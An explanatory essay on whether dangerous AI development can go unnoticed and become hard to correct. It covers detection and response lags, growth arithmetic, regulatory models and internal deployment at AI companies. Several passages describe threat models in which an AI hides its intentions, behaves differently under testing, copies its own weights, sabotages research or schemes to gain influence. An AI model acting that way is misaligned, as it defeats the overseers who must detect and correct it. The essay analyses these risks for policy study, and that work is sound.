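# Whether dangerous AI development can go unnoticed and become hard to correct

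## The claim and where it comes from

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People who study the risks of this work often worry that development could take a dangerous course without the knowledge of anyone able to stop it, and that the course would be hard to correct by the time they found out. To correct a dangerous course is to stop it, reverse it or make it safe, whether by pausing development, withdrawing a model, retraining it, shutting it down or dismantling the project behind it.

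*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the possible dangers by source: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in the organisations that build them, and AI systems that escape their makers' control. The worry that a danger could go unnoticed and become hard to correct applies across these categories. A stolen model, a reckless project and a system with goals nobody intended could each go unnoticed for a while.

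### From training to release

Much of the argument depends on what happens to a model, and in what order. A modern AI model is a very large neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections differ in strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

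The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on over a hundred experts, describes how a model gets its weights. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers call this computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. They then refine the raw model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model does what they want. They also test for abilities that could be dangerous, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions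 of dollars.

The company then puts the model to use, either internally, for its own staff and research, or externally, for customers. A model can be in use inside the company before anyone outside has heard of it. External release can be closed or open-weight. Under closed release, people reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the company keeps the weights and can alter the model or switch it off. Under open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. Models are increasingly used as agents, which means they are connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, with software that lets them plan and carry out a task in many steps. An agent needs much less human help than a chatbot does, so people also have fewer chances to step in before a mistake does harm.

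These stages differ in how fully they can be reversed, according to a footnote in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a short paper by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company can stop the public from misusing a model by withdrawing public access, and stop its staff from misusing it by ending internal use. But if the company only stops training the model, the weights remain on its machines, where a thief can still take them.

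### Two propositions

The claim is that a dangerous process in AI development can start and run for some time before anyone able to act knows of it, and that it is hard to correct once they do. Either part could be true without the other, but the problem would then be different and more ordinary.

Suppose a company runs a faulty model internally for a month, then notices, switches it off and repairs what it broke. That is a lapse, possibly a scandal. Its cost is whatever harm the model did in the month, and better monitoring would shorten the month. Now suppose a company announces that it will publish a model's weights, and then does so. Nobody can undo this: Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. But the step was visible beforehand. Critics could argue against it and a government could forbid it. (Visibility is no guarantee of a good decision.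 Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single research team that publishes a model with biological skills because it alone thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and the most optimistic team then decides for everyone.)

When dangerous AI development goes unnoticed and also becomes hard to correct, the usual remedies both fail. People cannot deliberate in advance, because they do not know there is anything to decide, and they cannot learn from the mistake afterward, because they cannot undo it. Evidence that development can go unnoticed does little to show that it can become hard to correct, and vice versa. For example, if developers build a model in secret and then delete it, that is evidence only that development can go unnoticed.

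"Undetected" could also mean undetected by the public, by the developer's own government or by a rival state. The public cannot switch off a model, but it can vote, protest and prepare. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards. People who know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of arbitrary scenes can be suitably distrustful, which makes them harder to fool than people who have never heard of it. The developer's own government can use legal force, but only if it knows there is something to use it on. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that policymakers and the public had limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies. A rival state can negotiate, threaten or speed up its own programme, but it has no right of entry and must judge from outside. This makes it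 possible for a covert project, one that its backers deliberately hide, to escape its notice.

Developers, who can shut a model down and are normally the first to know about a problem, can also miss things. A test may fail to bring out an ability that the model has. Bengio and colleagues found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected in testing. If a company hides a model from its government, a reporting law, an inspector or a whistleblower can still bring out the truth, because somebody knows it. But disclosure rules don't help much with a danger the developers themselves have missed, because they have nothing to disclose.

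"Hard to correct" also needs defining. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Correction may be impossible if the technical means are missing. For example, no one can delete copies of a model from machines they can't find. In other cases the means exist but using them would do serious harm, as when thousands of businesses depend on the model that regulators want withdrawn. And sometimes the harm would be tolerable, but the people who would have to act refuse because a company would lose its profits or a country its lead.

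The point of no return is the moment after which correction is impossible or far harder than before. Publishing a file can be such a moment, because the file can't be recalled. Political reluctance alone is not enough, because a bad accident can persuade a parliament to act. So even a very good argument that governments would be unwilling to act does not show that they would be unable to.

### Earlier versions of the worry

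Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made most of this claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people's ability to change a machine's course is not enough to avert a disaster, since they may lack the information that would lead them to act. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals from his limbs about where they are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The problem in these examples is that the machine acts too fast for the people in charge of it to keep up.

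David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the worry its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but lack the information to foresee its harms. Once the harms are plain, people lack the power to change it easily, because other technologies and interests have grown up around it and control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that designers in 1908 could have altered the car with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. The harms are now well known, but changing the car means changing much else. Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem in AI policy the "evidence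 dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave society exposed.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. If the two-part claim is right, AI development fails both parts of this test. Croy objected that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that someone who cannot predict harms at all cannot know how much to spend on it. A developer in a race might reasonably spend little. Croy thought most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, where partial prediction is possible and worth improving.

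The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation, much air pollution and even nuclear power among the risks that rich democracies have managed well. Regulators were often late to act on pollution and then caught up. But the article says such delay is tolerable only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. It also associates success with features such as a small number of facilities run by competent organisations, and trouble with features such as diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. AI has some of each. Frontier training takes so many chips that few organisations can do it, which should make inspection easier, but the capabilities of the resulting models are about as diffuse and weakly defined as those of any technology.

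In Collingridge's story nobody hides anything, because car makers in 1908 knew no more about future smog than anyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), added the possibility that an AI conceals the danger itself. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the system becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively. Third, it prepares covertly by forming a long-term plan, behaving agreeably and, if need be, escaping human control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase.

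If a system could do this, its good behaviour would stop being evidence of safety, since a harmless system and a patient hostile one would look alike. In 2014 this was a thought experiment that no observations supported. The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged one of the assumptions behind it, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had in mind something like the power of humans over mice, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the power of elephants over mice. His objection applies only to the second proposition, because a system might well conceal its intentions for a time and still be too weak to resist correction when someone found out.

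In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attributed the difficulty to the people watching AI rather than to the AI itself. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors feigning indifference. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but that when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. For artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, he expected many signs but no equivalent of an alarm, because each sign would remain open to dispute. Even insiders can misjudge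 what is possible, as the physicist Enrico Fermi did in 1939 when he was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He oversaw the first one three years later, and most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky added that it is not enough for somebody to discover the danger; the people who would have to act must also accept it, more or less together. His essay is about the arrival of general AI, though, which is much vaguer than whether a particular model can break into a particular kind of network. Testers can at least try to measure that ability. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. A somewhat arbitrary signal might therefore work if people had trained to respond to it.

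In 2025 attention turned to what AI companies do before release. METR warned that testing a model just before release does not address theft, misuse by staff or misbehavior by the model at earlier stages, and that companies were developing models in secret and announcing them only at release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. They used "internal deployment" to mean the use of a system only by its developer. On these accounts, dangerous development could begin unnoticed without a conspiracy or a deceptive machine, because a company might simply not have announced its product yet.

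### What has to be true

The claim is a chain, and every link has to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five steps had an 80% chance of holding given the steps before it. All five would then hold about one time in three. That figure is for a single dangerous process. Many companies train many models, and for the worst outcome the chain needs to hold only once. The steps are these:

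1. A dangerous process starts. A model acquires an ability or a tendency that could do large-scale harm, or people put a model to such a use.
2. Nobody able to act knows. Either the developers have missed the danger, or they know of it, do not act, and keep it from the governments that could. The time until someone able to act finds out is the detection lag.
3. Correction gets harder in the meantime. Copies spread, customers come to depend on the system, or whoever controls it gains power. Without this step, a late discovery would leave correction no harder than an early one.
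4. The response takes time. Those who learn of the danger have to believe it, agree on a remedy and carry it out. The time between their knowledge and an effective correction is the response lag.
5. The point of no return comes before the correction takes effect. Tests, reporting duties, outside inspectors and prepared shutdowns can break the chain here, if they shorten one of the lags or push that point further off.

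## How late detection and irreversibility work together

People can correct a dangerous process only if the two lags together end before the point of no return:

detection lag + response lag < time from the start of the process to the point of no return

Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability in January. The government finds out in June, thieves copy the model's weights in August, and the government makes the company lock the model down in October. Detection took five months and the response took four. Either delay alone would have fit within the seven months before the theft, but together they lasted nine. An inquiry could fairly blame the testers or the officials, since the lockdown would have come in time if either group had been three months faster.

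Discovering dangerous AI development late usually slows the response, because there is more to undo. Nobody knows in advance when the point of no return will come, so a government cannot work out how long it has to respond.

### What growth does to a lag

If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L months. The quantity could be the number of copies of a model, the number of businesses that depend on it, or some measure of what it can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months for one such measure, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, a quantity will be 5.7 times as large after a nine-month lag, compared with 2.4 times as large if it doubles every seven months.

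| Total lag | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

If correction becomes impossible once the quantity reaches eight times its starting size, society has three doublings in which to act. These take 21 months at the slower rate and just under 11 at the faster one, so a combined lag of a year would leave time for correction only at the slower rate. In general, the time available is D × log₂(N), where D is the doubling time and N is the ratio between the size at the point of no return and the size at the start. Because the time grows only with the logarithm of N, raising the point of no return adds little time. A safeguard that lets society tolerate twice the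 quantity adds one doubling, or 3.6 months at the faster rate, while shortening the response by six months saves six months at any rate.

Some dangers become visible when they reach a certain size. Faster growth brings them to that size sooner, which shortens the detection lag, but it doesn't shorten the response lag in the same way. If a danger becomes visible at a quarter of the size at which it becomes irreversible, two doublings remain, which take 14 months at the slower rate and 7.2 months at the faster one. A parliament that needs nine months to pass a law would be in time only at the slower rate, even though the danger became visible at the same size in both cases.

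The doubling time may also change while people wait. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's view that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. If a doubling time of 3.6 months halved midway through a nine-month lag, growth over the lag would be about 13-fold instead of 5.7-fold.

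### Why METR's time horizon is not a measure of danger

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. To introduce the measure, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software and research-engineering tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

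METR's estimate for the best models was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The pace had picked up on the way. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. (The 210 days are the seven-month rate in the table.)

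The growth formula needs only the doubling time, which is much more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum writer called ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible kind of systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put growth over nine months between 4.8-fold and 6.9-fold.

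Individual models are even harder to place. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. Its bounds are more than three and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at the latest pace, so a developer with a measurement this imprecise could pass a danger line a year before the test showed it.

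Even a precise horizon would be a poor guide to danger. A 5.7-fold longer horizon does not make a model 5.7 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has a true unit, one that always represents the same increase, as a degree Celsius does. Such measures can therefore rank models but cannot establish that one is twice as capable as another.

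The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress has recently accelerated most in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included some work that computers cannot check. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

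Horizons measured on real work inside companies are also much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, 3.6 months is too short a doubling time for messy, practical work.

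Finally, how much harm a model can do depends on things the horizon doesn't measure, such as who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and how it tends to behave when nobody is checking. The 50% threshold has no special meaning for harm either. A success rate far below 50% is enough for someone who can try a thousand times, but a scheme that has to stay hidden for weeks needs one far above 50%. So the 5.7-fold figure is best read as a warning about outdated information. A government that acts on a nine-month-old picture of what models can do will get a lot wrong, but nobody can convert that error into expected deaths.

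### The value of waiting

People who know they may discover a problem too late could wait until they know more before acting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting can be rational even for someone who does not mind risk. If a step cannot be undone and better information is coming, taking the step now gives up the chance to use that information. A simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out the value of that chance, which is called option value.

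Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case publishing would gain 10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing would lose 100. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so on these figures the company should not publish.

But suppose it can wait one period and run a test. The test catches a dangerous model with probability d and never gives a false alarm. The company publishes if the test finds nothing. Because the result comes later, the company multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is then worth:

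0.9 × [0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 100] = 0.9 × (10d − 1)

This is positive if d is above 0.1. The value is 3.6 with a test that catches half of all dangerous models, and 8.1 with a perfect test. A plan with an expected loss can therefore become well worth pursuing if the company tests first. If d is zero, the value is −0.9, because waiting without learning anything only postpones the expected loss.

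Now suppose the company chooses closed release, which lets it withdraw the model if something goes wrong and limits the loss to 20. Releasing immediately is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (7 + 2d), which is higher only if d exceeds about 0.39, and even a perfect test improves on immediate release by only 1.1. When people can correct mistakes with little loss, making a few is often better than waiting.

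In the example, each extra ten percentage points of d adds 0.9 to the value of waiting when nobody can limit the damage and the loss is 100. That is five times the 0.18 it adds when the loss is 20. Cutting the loss from 100 to 20 adds 7.2 to the value of waiting if the test catches nothing, but adds nothing if the test catches everything. Early detection and easy correction can therefore substitute for each other.

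Who learns the result also matters. If a company tests its model and tells nobody, d is zero for the government, however good the test was.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models the adoption of a new technology across many industries and years, which is closer to real decisions about AI than a single choice between yes and no. In the model, the technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, after which some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more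 to lose from an early mistake.

In this model, learning is public and goes on at the same rate whatever companies and regulators do, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Neither assumption fits AI well. Developers know more about their AI models than regulators do, and they learn much of it by building and using them. Learning through use can reverse the advice. In work by the economist Joshua Gans, summarised by Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, people learn about a technology's harms by adopting it, which generally favours faster adoption.

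Some dangers appear only at scale. Nobody can study how a million AI agents will affect a market while the agents are switched off, so in the two-period example d would be close to zero. This is probably the best argument against waiting. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, account for it in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by doing, as it scales the technology up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Learning by doing risks locking in something dangerous, because in the model the scale can never go back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

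The model also allows the two kinds of learning to depend on each other. A side effect might appear only after a technology has been in wide use for several years, so neither a short large trial nor a long small one would reveal it. Detecting such an effect requires scaling up the technology, then pausing further expansion long enough to see the result.

The firm knows more than the regulator and is more eager to keep scaling up the technology, either because it keeps a large share of the gains or because other people bear much of the harm. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or how eager it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which forbids the firm to scale up faster than the regulator would if it were in charge and had only its own information. Below the limit, the firm does as it likes and pays no tax. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns more.

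The paper's first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of eagerness the model allows. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm goes slower than the limit only when it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep its options open. If that is enough to hold back a firm with so much to gain, society also benefits from the slower pace.

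The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best worst-case outcome and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. Many other rules look sensible in advance but give the regulator a reason to abandon them later, and a firm that foresees this will plan for it.

Both results need strong assumptions. The technology must be either good or bad, and the firm must never be more cautious than society. A policy with the best worst case may also be mediocre on average. The most important assumption here is that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and can stop it from going further. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. If the technology's scale doubles every 3.6 months and the regulator's information is nine months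 old, a firm that ignores the limit could be at 5.7 times the permitted level before the regulator notices. Since the level cannot come back down, the regulator can then only stop further growth.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With hindsight they think the letter was premature, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot by building them. This is a fair point in favour of learning by doing, but years without a disaster are only weak evidence of safety if the harm would come as a rare and extreme event. In that case, according to their own 2024 paper, each quiet year makes the developer slightly more optimistic, and always just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator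 with the same beliefs would stop. They call this "weak optimism".

### When the remedy takes time to find

In these models, a regulator who learns of the danger can simply stop development. Often stopping is not enough, because people also need to find out how to make the system safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies how long that takes when there is a deadline.

His regulator makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard, meaning the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The second is that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead. Safety research lowers the hazard of all later models, but nobody knows how productive it is. Whatever the regulator does, meeting the ceiling takes at least:

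ln(hazard of the final model without protection ÷ ceiling) ÷ fastest possible monthly growth of safety knowledge

Gan quantifies this using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of human control. The final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If all the company's compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario implies, no policy could meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

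Those 17.2 months are a minimum response lag in the timing condition. Gan's regulator has no detection lag, since it measures the hazard perfectly from the first day. If nobody acted for the first nine months, while safety research continued with its usual 5% of compute, the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to about 0.71 by the same arithmetic.

Gan also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the scenario's value. The company spends the first year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Because its stock of chips has grown, development takes a smaller share of its compute, and the rest can go to safety. At that minimum productivity, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

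Timing matters a great deal because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month full-speed scenario. Gan works through a variant in which safety research becomes more productive as models improve, but half of what researchers learn from early models goes out of date. With a ceiling about three times as high as before, a year-long pause keeps both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the company pauses earlier, it learns too little of lasting use, and if it pauses later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. A regulator whose information was three months old could completely miss this window of about ten weeks.

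Slowing down can also do harm. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slower development adds to the first danger without reducing the second. A month's pause is worthwhile only if the safety knowledge it produces removes more future hazard than the extra month of exposure adds. On the scenario's full-speed path, with safety research at its usual share, a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. One of the rules Gan tests sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

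Gan says his figures are judgments rather than estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The 75% figure is also high by most standards. He cites one group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. His lower limit on the response time is more robust because it holds for any policy, as long as a ceiling requires knowledge that people do not yet have.

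### How fast the effects arrive

All of this could be right but matter less than it seems if AI's effects on the world arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they classed AI with electricity and the internet. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well find new drugs faster, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years.

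If they are right, the 3.6-month doubling time is often the wrong one to use. Suppose a danger becomes irreversible when most hospitals depend on a faulty system. The relevant doubling time is then that of adoption by hospitals, which have to buy the software, train staff and get legal approval. If adoption doubles every two years, it grows by only about 30% during a nine-month lag, which leaves plenty of time to correct the mistake.

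Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research and so shorten the doubling time further. They see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic is some evidence against their view, although AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to run it.

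But slow organisations also lengthen the response lag. Hospitals that took years to adopt a system may take years to replace it, and legislatures and regulators may be slow to act too. Slowness helps overall if the harm requires thousands of institutions to change their habits while the correction requires only one company to switch off a model. It doesn't help against a group that has stolen a model and uses it to attack computer networks, because the group doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt anything, while the defenders have to update their systems one organisation at a time.

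Kapoor and colleagues' proposals fit this second case better than their general thesis does. They agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to put much more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack has more time before the damage becomes permanent, even if nobody detects the attack any sooner.

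## AI developed and used inside companies before outsiders know

Ordinary product development can create a long detection lag. Suppose a company trains a model from January to April, gives it to its own researchers in May and starts selling it in November. For six months, the company uses a new and perhaps much stronger model while people outside may have no idea what it can do.

### What outsiders can see at each stage

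While a company is training a model, outsiders can at best learn about its equipment, such as how many chips it has bought or how much electricity its data centre uses. But the company could be using the same chips to train a new model, serve an old one to customers or run thousands of small experiments.

Companies sometimes let a few outsiders evaluate a model before its release. According to METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to the model through a programming interface for ten business days, and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Three weeks earlier, in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Such evaluators learn about a model before the public does,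 but late in its development, and much of what they learn is what the company has measured and decided to share.

Outsiders see least once staff start using the model. Stix and colleagues write that some employees, or even other AI systems, may have access to a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. They add that the company may also reserve the model for its most valuable work, such as research on the next model. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence either way on whether companies actually apply less scrutiny to internal models.

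Most people first hear of a model when the company releases it, along with test scores and a document on its abilities and risks. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, for example, in August 2022, according to its technical report, and announced the model seven months later, in March 2023. By then OpenAI's staff were using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Companies had good reasons for such a gap, since they spent much of it testing the model and making it safer. But the public could not have known whether OpenAI was being careful during those months.

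By late 2026, companies were publicly demonstrating models they had not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for the news site Axios that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians anywhere can check a proof, so outsiders know that these models exist and are extremely good at mathematics, but they can't test whether the models are also good at breaking into computer networks.

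### Why an unreleased model can already do harm

In January 2025 METR argued that testing an AI model just before release can be too late, because a model can endanger people who never use it while its maker is still deciding whether to sell it. Pre-release testing suits consumer products such as cars, which are mainly dangerous once people drive them. METR worried about theft, misuse by staff, and agents with unintended goals, which could sabotage AI research, copy their own weights to outside machines, or gain human supporters through persuasion or coercion. It compared AI development to work on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone has a product to sell. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and to secure the weights they already have before developing more powerful models.

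METR agreed that pre-release testing is probably necessary and conceded that secrecy provides some security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. The public also can't misuse a model that hasn't been released.

This last consideration may now be making companies more secretive. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with METR's basic point, saying that "keeping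 a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the replies Axios printed did not dispute that much stronger models existed. If companies respond to danger by withholding models, there will be less misuse by customers, but the public will know least about the most dangerous models and take longer to find out about them.

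### How AI research could feed on itself

A company might also keep a model to itself because using it for AI research is worth more than selling it. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that automates their work can improve its models faster, and the improved models can automate more of the work. They expect a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company pulls further ahead, and think companies may cut back on external releases to gain a competitive advantage.

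Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which helps them finish a better successor sooner. The successor can work for longer without instructions, so they give it larger tasks. The amount of finished work then grows much faster than the number of people who can check it. Each person reviews a smaller share, and the company starts using AI to check AI. After a few rounds of this, AI systems have made many of the decisions behind the newest model, and no human has looked closely at most of them.

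Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who also leads AI research at Meta, thinks this stage has already begun. According to Jeong Seung-pil's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), she told the *Wall Street Journal* that people can no longer keep up with monitoring AI agents without the help of other AI systems.

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. One is loss of control. In their scenario, a company unknowingly uses a "scheming" system, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. This work gives the system access to more and more resources and influence over later models, so it doesn't need to break out of anything.

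The other outcome is an unseen concentration of power, which could happen even if the AI does exactly what the company wants. In this scenario, the company's AI research accelerates into an "intelligence explosion", a burst of self-reinforcing progress that outsiders don't see. The company gains economic and political power that nobody outside can restrain. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

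Both scenarios were hypothetical in 2025. They require AI to speed up AI research substantially, and there is now some evidence on whether it does.

### Whether the loop is running

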